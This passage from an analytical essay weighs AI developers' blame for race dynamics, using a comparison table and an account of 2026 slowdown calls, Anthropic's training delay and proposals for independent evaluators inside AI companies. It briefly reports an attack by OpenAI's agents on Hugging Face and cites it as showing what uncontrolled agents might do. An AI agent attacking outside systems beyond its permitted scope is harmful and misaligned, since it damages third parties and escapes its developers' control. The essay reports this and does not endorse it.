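| DeepMind's founding and sale | One careful laboratory | Weak | Probably within a few years | Low once Google owned it |
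| OpenAI's founding | A safer rival to Google | Bostrom's book | A rival was likely, perhaps years later | High until investors arrived in 2019 |
| Public warnings about AI | Preventing a disaster | Little beyond Yudkowsky's own early enthusiasm | The idea was already public | None |
| RLHF and GPT-3 | Safety research | A 2019 paper by OpenAI's own staff, before GPT-3 | Perhaps a year or two for GPT-3; disputed for RLHF | Low after publication |
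| Anthropic's founding and growth | Safety research at the frontier | OpenAI's Charter and example | Another strong competitor by about 2025 | Partial, since it can still slow down |
| ChatGPT launch | Feedback and a product | General warnings only | Within months | Some in the first weeks |
| Open-weight releases | Research, business and reputation | Bostrom on openness | Within about three months for LLaMA and R1's method | None |
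| US–China race framing | National advantage, sometimes funding | A 2018 paper on race rhetoric | Rivalry was likely anyway, a race to AGI less so | Partial, through diplomacy |

These columns can't be added up into a score, because good intentions and irreversibility can't be measured on the same scale, but they do allow some comparisons. LLaMA's release was permanent, yet it probably made little difference to when capable open models arrived. GPT-3 was also hard to undo, no other company was clearly about to build anything like it, and OpenAI's own staff had warned about competition beforehand. The defence of GPT-3 therefore relies on OpenAI's good intentions more heavily than the defence of any of the other seven cases relies on the developer's intentions.

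Reversibility is also a reason to blame OpenAI's leaders more for bringing in investors than for founding the laboratory, because they could have closed it fairly easily before the investors came in.

### Whether later conduct changes blame

Altman and Amodei cannot now change what they knew when they founded their companies, just as a motorist who hits a pedestrian cannot change how carefully he was driving by stopping to help instead of fleeing. But their actions now can show how seriously they meant what they said, and can earn them new credit or blame.

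AI companies and their staff called for a slowdown several times in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how AI systems were taking over a growing share of AI development. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company proposed a worldwide agreement to pause or at least slow development of frontier models.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary and did not ask for an immediate one. Willison (2026) lists Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

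Signing the letter committed nobody to slowing down, so it is weak evidence that anyone was willing to. It could still be useful, because a company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs some reason to think they might. Altman went further that month when he said, according to Axios, that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training.

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down now because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without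 waiting for others.

He also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about today's dangers from the weak models of the time. If he is right, safety researchers lost less time to most of the acts in the table than critics think. This view suits his interests, since he heads a company founded in 2021, and he considers only what researchers could have learned from the models. With a slower start, there might also be fewer rich competitors to bring into an agreement now.

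Altman agreed with the essay and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't endorse any specific policy. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

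Amodei's company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

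On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News adds that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work but is still running smaller experiments.

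Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, as Tech Trenches complains. But according to the same post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share-sale filing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. Six weeks is also a real sacrifice if the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader reduces the danger in this way, by using part of its lead to take precautions.

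The promise about evaluators has gone less well. Amodei says the evaluators have started work, but thezvi says the companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Altman and Brockman responded to the November essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become. This is only a proposal, and OpenAI gives up much less by making it than it would by accepting a delay.

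Anthropic deserves credit for the delay, but the delay weakens one of its earlier excuses. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody. In November it postponed its next big training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic may have had a larger lead by then, and a six-week delay is much easier than an open-ended pause. But AI companies can no longer say that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down alone, and will find it harder to explain why they didn't try sooner.
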